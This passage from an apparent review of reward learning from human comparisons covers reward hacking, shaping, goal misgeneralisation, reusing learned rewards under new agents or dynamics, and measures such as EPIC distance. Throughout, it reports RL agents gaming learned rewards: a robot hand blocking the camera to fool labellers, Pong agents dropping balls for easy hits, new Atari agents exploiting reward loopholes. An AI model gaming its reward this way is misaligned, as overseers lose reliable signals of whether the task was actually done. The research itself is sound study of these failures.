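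The effect also carried over to a real robot arm. In 120 attempts per condition, the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the coded signal.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general vision-language model supplied the reward by judging whether a robot had completed a nut-assembly task. The model often reported success too early, and the agent collected more and more predicted reward during training without ever completing the task.

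### When people compare by a different goal

In Tien's experiments, the labels were correct, but the reward model learned the wrong reward from them. In other cases, the labels themselves reflect a goal other than the intended one, so even a reward model that fit them perfectly would fail.

The clearest example is the robot that fooled people by putting its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. It didn't change the people or the goal.

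The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues provide more cases. The aim in Pong is to get the ball past the other player's paddle, but the human labellers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. They did the same in Breakout, where the player is supposed to destroy bricks with the ball. Ibarz and colleagues explain that dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. For example, if the learned reward gives 1 for a hit and subtracts 0.2 for a lost ball, an agent that lets a difficult ball go and hits the next one gains 0.8, even though losing the ball counts against it in the game.

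It isn't clear why people judged this way. The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their labellers lists hitting the ball ahead of breaking blocks for Breakout, but for Pong it mentions only getting the ball past a paddle. A 1.7-second clip is also more likely to show a hit than a point, so hits may have been all that people could judge by.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not. This was reasonable, but it made the agent passive. Standing still is the safest way to avoid dying, and points are so rare that the agent had few clips from which to learn that moving was worth the risk. The game's sensitivity to labelling mistakes also contributed to the poor result.

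Training on Pong also went wrong with error-free synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents only on comparisons collected at the beginning, when the agent was still acting at random. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A random player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips probably showed how points are lost but gave little information about how to win them.

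### When rewarding progress helps and when it traps the agent

Rewarding something other than the final goal isn't always harmful. Christiano and colleagues told people comparing clips of the Ant robot to prefer those in which it stood upright, and to use speed only to break ties. The researchers thought this was why human labels had worked better than synthetic ones on that task. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus was less useful.

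In Enduro, the agent is supposed to overtake other cars, which rarely happens by chance. The labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn before it had ever passed one. With synthetic labels, the same algorithm scored about 0. But Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their agent scored 1,400 to 1,600 with synthetic labels and no demonstrations. Rewarding partial progress therefore made up for the first algorithm's poor exploration, and an algorithm that explores better may need such rewards less.

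Whether shaping helps seems to depend on the easiest way to collect the extra reward. The easiest way to keep making progress towards passing cars is to pass them. An Ant robot could collect the reward for being upright by standing still, but when both robots in a comparison are upright, the faster one wins, so the labels still favour progress towards the goal. In Pong, however, an agent can keep collecting reward for hitting the ball without ever scoring, and in Montezuma's Revenge it can avoid death by doing nothing. It also matters whether the agent loses the reward when it loses the progress. If falling back behind a car removes as much reward as catching up with it added, the agent gains nothing by doing both repeatedly.

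Ibarz and colleagues saw the harmful kind of shaping in games that are hard to explore. Their labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. Heading towards a door is worth rewarding once, but a reward model that scores single moments gives the same reward to the first approach and the hundredth. BeamRider, in which the player shoots enemy ships, was the only one of the nine games where the agent did better with human labels than with synthetic ones. The researchers thought shaping was the probable reason.

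The evidence for this is thin. Christiano and colleagues did one training run per task with human labels, and neither team varied the shaping while keeping everything else the same. The explanation based on the easiest behaviour fits the cases, but nobody has tested it directly on them.

### Comparisons of the agent's current behaviour

The usual response to these failures is online feedback. Once an agent starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, people see the exploit in its clips and reject it, which changes the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they stopped updating the reward model. When comparisons continued, performance sometimes dropped and then recovered.

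Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten new runs from the current agent, had the program compare them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training the reward model and the agent. Test accuracy stayed high, but the agent still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration. It may matter that they added the new comparisons to the full original set, whereas in the Atari games Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

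Online feedback also can't correct labellers' own mistakes about the goal. In Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, labellers compared the agent's behaviour throughout training and kept approving the hits and penalising the deaths. Online feedback can correct behaviour that people recognise as bad, such as putting a spoon behind someone's head.

### Better coverage and stated reasons

If the recorded runs had included spoons behind the head, the reward model could have learned that this is bad. Choosing comparisons well can have a similar effect. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses very simple grid tasks with a misleading clue. In one, the agent walks to a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and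 stops there, calm water is a sign of success, but the water also calms when the agent stops anywhere else.

Chen and colleagues' method sorts whole runs into a ranking and always adds the run whose place in the ranking would give the reward model the most information. In an empty grid it scored 18.1 on average, compared with 12.9 for ordinary comparisons. In a grid with lava, the scores were 17.7 and 8.7. The ordinary method's averages are low because it sometimes learned a completely wrong goal. Each average covers only five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also chooses the most informative comparisons, in its case from recorded data, and adjusts the discount factor to keep the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

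To keep the agent close to the recorded runs, Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from those runs and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the two differed. The penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths they tried. The agent found ways to exploit it as well, and the results got worse.

People can also state why they prefer a clip. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the reward model can learn "pick the red one" without making an error. Adding the reason "because it is larger" removes the ambiguity.

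Their method turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the network uses to represent a clip. It then splits the reward into two parts:

$$r = r_\parallel + r_\perp$$

The part r∥ depends only on what lies along that direction, and r⊥ on everything else. Training requires r∥ to explain the preference. In the stricter version, it also pushes r⊥ towards the same value for both clips, so that colour can't determine the comparison.

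In a simulated task of picking the larger of two cubes, Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours after training. The ordinary reward model, trained on that task alone, chose correctly in 54% of comparisons. The model trained with reasons on two tasks chose correctly in 82%, and in 78% when only a quarter of the training comparisons came with a reason. With camera images instead of measured positions, where colour is more prominent, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 17%, while the model trained with reasons reached 71%.

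Varied training tasks helped even without reasons. When the researchers trained the ordinary image model on four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, its accuracy on the same test rose from 17% to 53%. With both reasons and varied tasks, accuracy reached 96%. But a program generated all of these labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks each reason named exactly the property that mattered. People may give vaguer reasons, and labellers who favour hits in Pong would presumably give hits as their reason.

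Removing irrelevant inputs serves the same purpose, and it worked well in Reacher. It requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, though, and removing colour or the other drawer from a camera image is harder than removing a joint speed from a list. Luo and colleagues came close with a method they call re-rendering. After each run, the simulator redraws the images with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position, and Robometer scores the redrawn images. If the robot opens the upper drawer when the instruction doesn't mention it, the redrawn images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object.

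Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use no comparisons in *Dream2Reward*. They train a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next, and reward the robot when the actual change is close to the prediction in direction and size. They report less reward hacking, including with a real robot. A spinning arm would presumably score badly, since no successful demonstration contains that movement.

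### Coded checks and their limits

If one measurement checks the goal, a programmer can often code it directly instead of learning it from comparisons. The results support using a coded check where one exists. A coded signal prevented the wrong-drawer failures, and a single coded input fixed the failure on Itch Scratching. Comparisons can then cover what the check leaves out, such as how gently the robot moves. However, the 2017 backflip showed that hours of work on a formula can produce a clumsier result than an hour of comparisons.

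Coded checks can be wrong too. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines robot runs that an automatic check marked as successful although the robot hadn't done the task. In two simulated tasks, the robot's own movement data distinguished these runs from real successes, but the distinction depended on speed differences of about one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator records such differences perfectly, but a real robot's sensors would miss them. Similarly, a program can read a drawer's exact position in simulation, but a real robot has to estimate it, and the agent may learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

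Whichever reward developers use, its accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor predictor of how good the resulting agent will be. Tien and colleagues found accurate reward models that led to bad agents. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, across 12 sets of recorded control data, reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to agents of similar quality. The only reliable test is to train an agent and look at what it does. The drawer experiment shows that checking its success rate alone isn't enough.

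### A correct reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that gets a reward of 1 for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still finds its way skilfully to the corner and gets no reward.

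An earlier example comes from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so agents learned to run to the right instead of getting the coin. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, researchers showed in 2022 that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels prevented this.

Rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. If a share α of the mazes have the cheese outside the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α in average reward, or 0.01 when α = 1%. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at the policy of always going to the corner.

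In the experiments, ordinary training on random mazes produced mice that sought the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then had a second program choose the training mazes in which the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, was highest. A mouse that ignores cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is outside the corner, so it is trained on these mazes increasingly often. With this method, 1% was enough for the corner task too, and some versions needed even less. In a harder game with keys and chests, the method did worse than training on random mazes when the second program had to estimate the best possible result from experience, because its estimates were biased.

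We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward the agent trained on. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the spinning arm a higher score than the arm that reached its target, so the reward was wrong. The mouse in the empty corner gets 0 and would get 1 for reaching the cheese, so the reward is correct and the agent learned the wrong goal.

Whether the error is in the reward model or in the agent's aim affects the choice of remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes their method looks for. A reward learned from comparisons is probably least reliable in rare situations, because few clips show them. Searching for high regret could then find errors in the reward model as easily as errors in the agent's aim, and training on those situations would reinforce the reward model's errors.

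## Training a new agent on a reward learned earlier

Developers may want to reuse a reward model trained alongside one agent to train a second agent with a larger network or a better learning algorithm, or to train the same robot on a different floor. If the learned reward captures what people want, this should work without any new comparisons.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that if a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model was only a training aid. That may be enough for developers who need one agent for one fixed environment, since they can keep the agent and discard the reward.

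Tests of transfer differ in what changes between learning the reward and using it:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent | An untrained network learns the same game from the finished reward model |
| The dynamics | The same robot has to walk under stronger gravity |
| The task | A reward model that learned from some robot tasks has to judge another |
| The domain | A reward model that learned from ordinary conversations has to judge computer code |

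The dynamics are the rules that determine which situation follows each action. The goal stays the same when the agent or the dynamics change, so if the agent behaves badly, the reason can't be that people now want something else, as it could be with a new task or domain.

### New agents in Atari games

To test a reward model, researchers stop updating it and train a new agent from random initial weights on the model's scores alone, a process called relearning. They then grade the agent by the true reward.

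Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on previously learned rewards in all nine of their Atari games. For each game, they took the reward model from the best training run with the full 6,800 comparisons, froze it and trained an agent on it from scratch. The new agents didn't do significantly better than agents trained with online feedback in any game, even though their reward stayed fixed during training and reflected every comparison from the start. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that training the agent and the reward model together isn't harmful in itself.

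In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward kept rising during training while their game score collapsed, because they had found loopholes in the reward.

These reward models had already trained one successful agent, but they still contained loopholes because online feedback closes only those that the first agent finds. A new agent starts from different random weights and tries different things, and nobody corrects the reward when it finds a new loophole.

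These are the three games that are hard to explore, which may matter. The first agents relied on an expert's recordings there, and this probably kept them to a narrow range of play. If so, the reward model had little information about play outside that range.

### When a better first agent leaves a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make relearning fail. Their main test used HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, and gave the reward model all the inputs needed to compute the true reward. In each run, a program provided 2,000 labels for 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds.

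The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds, for a total of up to 8 million steps. At each setting, they learned a reward ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model. More training improved the first agent, as expected, but made the new agents worse.

The number of comparisons was the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from what the clips showed. In an example from the 8-million-step condition, most clips showed the robot already running well, while in one from the 1-million-step condition, they showed a wide range of speeds. McKinney and colleagues suggest that when nearly all the clips are good, the reward model overfits to good behaviour and learns little about how to get from bad behaviour to good. The first agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent needs it immediately because it starts out behaving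 badly.

Suppose the robot takes 800,000 steps to learn to run well. With 8 million steps in total, the first agent trains for 160,000 steps per round and runs well after five rounds, so only about 200 of the 2,000 comparisons show its behaviour before that point. With 1 million steps in total, it trains for 20,000 steps per round and runs well after 40 rounds, so about 1,600 of the comparisons show its earlier behaviour.

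The better result of Tien and colleagues for the same robot fits this explanation, since their comparisons covered runs of every quality.

McKinney and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, for instance by adding clips of poor running to a set that lacked them. The effect also didn't appear in a 10×10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. New agents did slightly better there than the first agents, and training the first agents for longer didn't hurt the new ones. The researchers suspect that the grid is too simple for partial failures, because the first agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

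Similar failures occur when a reward is learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, studied adversarial imitation, in which a network called the discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The agent earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator trains only on good imitations and loses the ability to recognise poor ones. On HalfCheetah, the final discriminator gave poor running a higher reward than good running, which would mislead any new agent trained on that reward from scratch.

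This suggests that old comparisons are worth keeping if developers want to reuse the reward. Keeping only the latest labels, as Christiano and colleagues did for the Atari games, removes the comparisons an untrained agent would need most.

### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues also built a small environment to study a possible remedy. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20×20 grid into two rooms, and the agent gets its reward for staying in the inside room. Because the first agent usually stays there, few clips show the outside room, and the reward model's scores for that room are mostly guesswork.

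When a single network supplied the reward, some new agents did much better than the first agent, and almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. The network had given some squares of the outside room high scores that no comparison supported. If one of these scores is higher than any in the inside room, the best policy under the learned reward is to leave the inside room.

When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent trained alongside those networks. Averaging made almost no difference to the first agents, so a researcher who looked only at those agents would have seen no reason to use it.

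Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes about squares they have no data on. Suppose squares in the inside room score 10. If one network gives an outside square 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, and the agent stays inside. More generally, averaging five independent errors of similar size reduces the typical error by about 55%.

Averaging helps much less if all the networks make the same mistake. For instance, five networks trained on the spoon-feeding runs may all learn that further back is better, and their average will then be wrong too. The two-room result is the only evidence here that averaging helps. The HalfCheetah experiments used single networks, and McKinney and colleagues warn that what works in a small grid may not work in larger systems. They also say it's unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

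Relearning can work well. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model on an additional task, predicting the next situation from the current one and the action. This task needs no labels, so it can use every step the agent has taken, not just those in compared clips. With 50 synthetic comparisons, a simulated two-legged walker averaged 62% to 66% of the performance it reached with the true reward, compared with 21% without the additional task.

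Metcalf and colleagues then froze the reward models and used them to train new agents in the same environments. On the walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the first ones. On a four-legged robot, they did better than the first ones, and learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, when the reward model had been trained with the exercise and on more than 200 comparisons. Without the exercise, whether they did better or worse than the first ones depended on the number of comparisons.

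These relearning experiments, from 2018 to 2024, used synthetic labels, so they don't show how well a reward learned from people's comparisons works for training a new agent. The 2026 drawer experiment also trained a robot on a frozen reward model, but the robot had already learned the task by imitation.

### A shortcut that the old reward penalises

A change in the dynamics is harder to handle, because a reward that leads every new agent to the best policy in the old environment can still lead to a bad policy in the new one.

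Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. The route to the left takes six steps. The route to the right takes only two, but a locked door blocks it after the first step. If someone unlocks the door, the left route is worth −6 and the right route −2, so a new agent trained with the same reward learns to use the door.

Now suppose the reward model had learned optimal advantages, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. While the door was locked, every step to the left was the best action and scored 0. A step to the right took the robot from six steps away to seven, wasting that step and the one needed to return, so it scored −2. Pushing against the locked door wasted one step and scored −1. If these scores stay the same after the door opens, the right route scores −2 + −1 = −3 and the left route scores 0, so the agent takes the left route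 even though it is longer.

The kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues see in the optimal advantage is called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every situation, and rewards the agent for moving to a higher one:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the next situation. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a term never changes the best policies, whatever the dynamics. If the outcomes of actions are certain and Φ(s) is the best total reward still available from s, the shaped reward equals the optimal advantage.

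This seems to contradict the example, where the advantages led to the wrong route. The difference is whether the reward takes account of where the robot actually ends up. In the formula, s′ is the real next situation. If we keep the old potentials but apply the formula after the door opens, the step through the door scores −1 + 0 − (−7) = 6, because the robot jumps from a place worth −7 to the goal. (The example ignores discounting, so γ is 1.)

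| Reward | Left route | Right route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 per step | −6 | −2 | Right |
| Shaping that uses the real next situation | 0 | −2 + 6 = 4 | Right |
| Old optimal advantages | 0 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Left |

With the real next situation, the right route is ahead by 4, the same as under the original cost. The old advantages depend only on the situation and the action, so they are still the values for a locked door. Luo, Cao and Yu identify this as a general reason why learned rewards fail under new dynamics. Christiano and colleagues' reward models for simulated robots also scored an observation and an action, without the next observation.

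What people judge when they compare clips matters much more when the learned reward is transferred to a new environment than when the environment stays fixed. Exact advantages save an agent from planning ahead because they contain information about the old environment, which may be wrong in the new one. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to new dynamics as one reason to recover the underlying reward instead of using the advantages directly.

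### Reward changes that comparisons can't detect

The underlying reward can be recovered only if the comparisons contain enough information to identify it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited comparisons. They assumed that people judge by partial return and make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

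Comparisons of clips turn out to be very informative. If they include clips of different lengths, they reveal the reward of every transition that can happen, where a transition is a situation, an action and the situation that follows. They even reveal potential-based shaping. Within a clip, all the potentials cancel except those at the two ends, so shaping a clip of L steps changes its partial return by

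$$\gamma^L\,\Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping changes the total rewards of clips by different amounts when they start and end in different places, which affects the comparisons. Complete runs are less informative about shaping. The potential at the end of a run is zero by definition, and if the run never ends, discounting shrinks its effect to zero. If the potential is also the same at every starting point, shaping changes the total reward of every complete run equally, so comparing those runs cannot reveal the shaping.

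Judgements based on regret provide less information about the reward. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, Φ(s), so neither the differences between those values nor the advantages change. In the door example, people who judge by regret would give the same answers whether the reward was a penalty of 1 per step or the shaped version, so no number of comparisons in that environment could distinguish the two.

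Regret also can't distinguish between rewards that differ across an action's random outcomes but have the same average. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability. A reward of 4 for reaching A and 0 for reaching B has the same average as a reward of 2 for reaching either, so the action has the same advantage in both cases. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to A, it earns 4 under the first reward and 2 under the second.

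The table shows which changes to the reward can be detected from comparisons. The entries for regret follow from a related theorem by Skalse and colleagues about an agent whose choices depend only on optimal advantages.

| Change to the reward | Clips judged by partial return | Complete runs judged by partial return | Clips judged by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant added to every step | Hidden if clips are equally long | Hidden if runs are equally long | Hidden if runs never end |
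| Potential-based shaping | Revealed | Hidden if all starting points have the same potential | Hidden |
| Reward moved between chance outcomes, with the same average | Revealed | Revealed | Hidden |
| Any change to transitions that can't happen | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The change in the last row matters because new dynamics can make impossible transitions possible. While the door was locked, the robot never went through it, so a reward model could give that step +100 or −100 without contradicting any comparison. For regret-like data, Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the dynamics change, a learned reward can take any average value in the new environment and still fit all the comparisons people made in the old one.

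The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next situation. It doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the current situation and the action, though these can still contain outdated advantages. The result also covers every reward that would fit the data, whereas a real network usually gives similar inputs similar scores. Transfer is therefore not guaranteed, but the result doesn't show that it will usually fail.

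Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, since each can provide information about the reward that the others don't. In the example, a few comparisons made with the door open would show that going through it is better. This only helps with changes that developers anticipate.

### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Training an agent on a learned reward shows how the agent behaves in one environment, which can miss mistakes in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, as it should, so the mistake doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. A correct reward can also look bad because the agent's training failed.

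Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward R with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average 𝔼 is over randomly chosen situations S and S′ and a random action A. If shaping has lowered the reward for leaving s by Φ(s), the term −R(s,A,S′) adds the same amount back. The first term in the brackets does this for s′, and the last removes constants. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and convert it to a distance:

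$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only in scale, shaping or an added constant have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. In the door example, the penalty of 1 per step and its shaped version have a distance of 0, which is right because both lead to the shortcut. The old advantages are farther from both.

Gleave and colleagues report that EPIC distance predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do. They also prove that it limits how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward, even under new dynamics. The loss is at most

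$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is at least 1 and grows if the agents often make transitions that are rare in the sample. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and rewards of +1 or −1, the limit is 1,600 times the distance, while no agent could lose more than 200 anyway. The distance has to be below 0.125, which means a correlation above 0.97, before the limit says anything.

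K is usually much larger than 1. A 10×10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of a square, an action and a next square, but if each action always has the same result, only 400 of them can happen. Two rewards that agree on every impossible combination but are opposites on the possible ones would have a correlation of about 0.98 and an EPIC distance of about 0.1, yet they would train agents to do opposite things. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC can guarantee that a small distance means a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

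EPIC includes impossible transitions by design, because new dynamics may make them possible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore averages over inputs unlike any the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores are inaccurate. For example, a random pair of situations may show a walking robot standing and then, a fraction of a second later, lying on its back.

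EPIC was also misleading in one relearning test. In McKinney and colleagues' 10×10 grid, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true reward began to grow after the first agent had trained for 400,000 steps, but the new agents didn't get worse.

Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a substitute from a large set of human data and measuring other rewards against it. The distances add up, so if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.1 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But this requires first establishing how close the substitute is to the true reward. EPIC remains a standard reference, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) takes it as a starting point.

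### Rewards that leave out actions or dynamics

Making a reward depend only on the state is one way to keep the old environment's dynamics out of it. Such a reward can give the goal a high score without scoring actions by where they used to lead. But it can't express goals about the actions themselves, such as using little force.

Leaving the agent's action out of the reward model's input also doesn't prevent loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues' Atari reward models scored only what was on the screen, and new agents still found ways to exploit them, even though the game hadn't changed.

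Most of the evidence on changed dynamics comes from demonstrations. Luo, Cao and Yu's DARL method keeps information about actions but tries to remove information about their consequences. It compresses the situation and the action into a list of numbers, with a penalty when those numbers help predict the next situation. The discriminator computes the reward from these numbers alone. DARL also saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages all the copies, so that the reward can still be used to judge agents that are just starting to learn.

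They learned rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity, then trained new agents under gravity ranging from about half to nearly twice normal. After each update, they checked if the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. By chance, the two would agree about half the time. The table compares DARL with two versions of an earlier adversarial method, one of which used a reward based only on the situation.

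| Robot | DARL | Situation only | Situation and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 91% | 57% | 53% |
| HalfCheetah | 92% | 29% | 51% |
| Hopper | 93% | 56% | 24% |
| Walker2d | 94% | 61% | 42% |

Leaving out actions improved agreement on three of the four robots, but not by enough to train a good agent. With DARL's reward, new agents did nearly as well as with the true reward, while those trained on the other learned rewards failed to learn. Without the penalty on dynamics information, HalfCheetah could still learn under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed. Too large a penalty also hurt, because it removed information the reward needed.

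DARL removes dynamics information, whereas Metcalf and colleagues, working with comparisons, added it by training the reward model to predict the next situation. Both approaches can be right, because Metcalf and colleagues trained new agents only in the original environment, where knowing what an action leads to helps the reward model generalise from a few labels. Under different gravity, the same predictions would be wrong, and a reward that relies on them could mislead the agent as the old advantages did at the unlocked door. Neither team tested its method in the other's setting, so it isn't known whether removing dynamics information would also help a reward learned from comparisons.

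## Transfer to new tasks, robots and scenes

A reward model trained to score drawer opening can't judge how well a robot pours water. It still outputs a number for every step of a pouring task, but that number measures how closely the scene resembles good moments in drawer opening. The old reward can even be the opposite of the right one. The same image of a half-open drawer shows progress if the robot should open the drawer and a setback if it should close it, so no network can score the image correctly without information about the task.

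To help a reward model transfer, developers usually give it a written instruction along with the video and train it on many tasks at once. Robot recordings alone contain too few objects and words for this, so developers start from networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. These networks already link pictures of a mug with the word "mug", so training on robot videos only has to teach them what counts as success.

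A reward model that takes instructions may still fail to transfer to new tasks. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on top of frozen image and text encoders, using 24 simulated tasks. A program labeled pairs of moments by comparing their known rewards. Rewording the instructions lowered the share of pairs ranked correctly by only 0.2 percentage points. On a task left out of training, closing a drawer, the share fell from 93% to 51%, which is about chance, even though the training tasks included opening a drawer.

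That figure overstates the failure, because the true reward for closing the drawer is mostly all-or-nothing and so barely distinguishes one moment of a random run from another. On expert runs, Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking that is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for chance and −1 for a reversed order, fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Krack and colleagues trained policies only on tasks the reward model had seen, so it's unknown whether a robot could have learned the new task from its scores.

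### Learning from videos of other robots

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier step towards general reward models. Its model takes a video and an instruction but no motor commands, so it can learn from recordings of any robot.

Its training signal differs from human comparisons. In each batch of captioned videos, the model learns to score a video higher with its own caption than with the captions of the others. It also learns that the score shouldn't fall during a successful run. If S(v₁:ₜ, c) is the score of the first t frames with caption c, the penalty for falling scores is

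$$\sum_t \max\big(0,\; S(v_{1:t},c) - S(v_{1:t+1},c)\big)$$

For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.1, because the score drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The model learns which videos fit a description and which frames come later, without anyone judging which of two runs was better. Later frames are better only if the recorded robot kept making progress.

Alakuijala and colleagues trained the model on 698,000 captioned recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many robotics labs. They then used it on 25 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated Sawyer arm. Sawyer arms appear in only 0.33% of the recordings. For each task, they trained agents from scratch, some with only a sparse reward (1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise) and others with the model's score as well.

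On tasks that agents solved both with and without the score, adding it reduced the experience they needed by an average factor of 2.1. Three tasks improved by a factor of six or seven, so if 2.1 is a plain average, the rest improved by a factor of at most about 1.5. Over all 25 tasks, the success rate was 63% with the score and 58% without it, each with a standard error of four points. Alakuijala and colleagues measured success after the amount of training that an agent needs with Meta-World's hand-written reward. Videos of other robots therefore helped a lot on a few tasks but only a little on average.

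Data from the same simulated robot helped more. After training on 40 Meta-World tasks, the model raised agents' success on six unseen tasks from 41% to 72%. In a separate ranking test on held-out tasks, 80% of the time it picked the one successful run out of six, compared with 17% by chance. Since all the agents also received the true completion signal, these experiments don't show whether the learned score would be enough on its own.

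### How Robometer builds its comparisons

Frame order is a poor measure of progress in failed runs, where later frames can be worse than earlier ones, as when a robot picks up a marker and then drops it. *Robometer*, the reward model that Luo and colleagues tested in their drawer experiment, learns from failures by comparing whole runs. *SPUR* (2025) had already combined comparisons with predictions of progress.

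Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 runs from 21 kinds of robot, along with some simulations and videos of people. Most are successful demonstrations, but about 140,000 come from datasets that include failures. The network starts from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with four billion parameters, and takes eight frames of each run as input.

The progress loss applies mainly to demonstrations. Frame t of T has a target of t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The network predicts a probability for each of ten intervals between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target.

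For the comparison loss, the network takes the instruction and both videos as input and outputs a single number z. It predicts that the first run is better with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss is again the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label.

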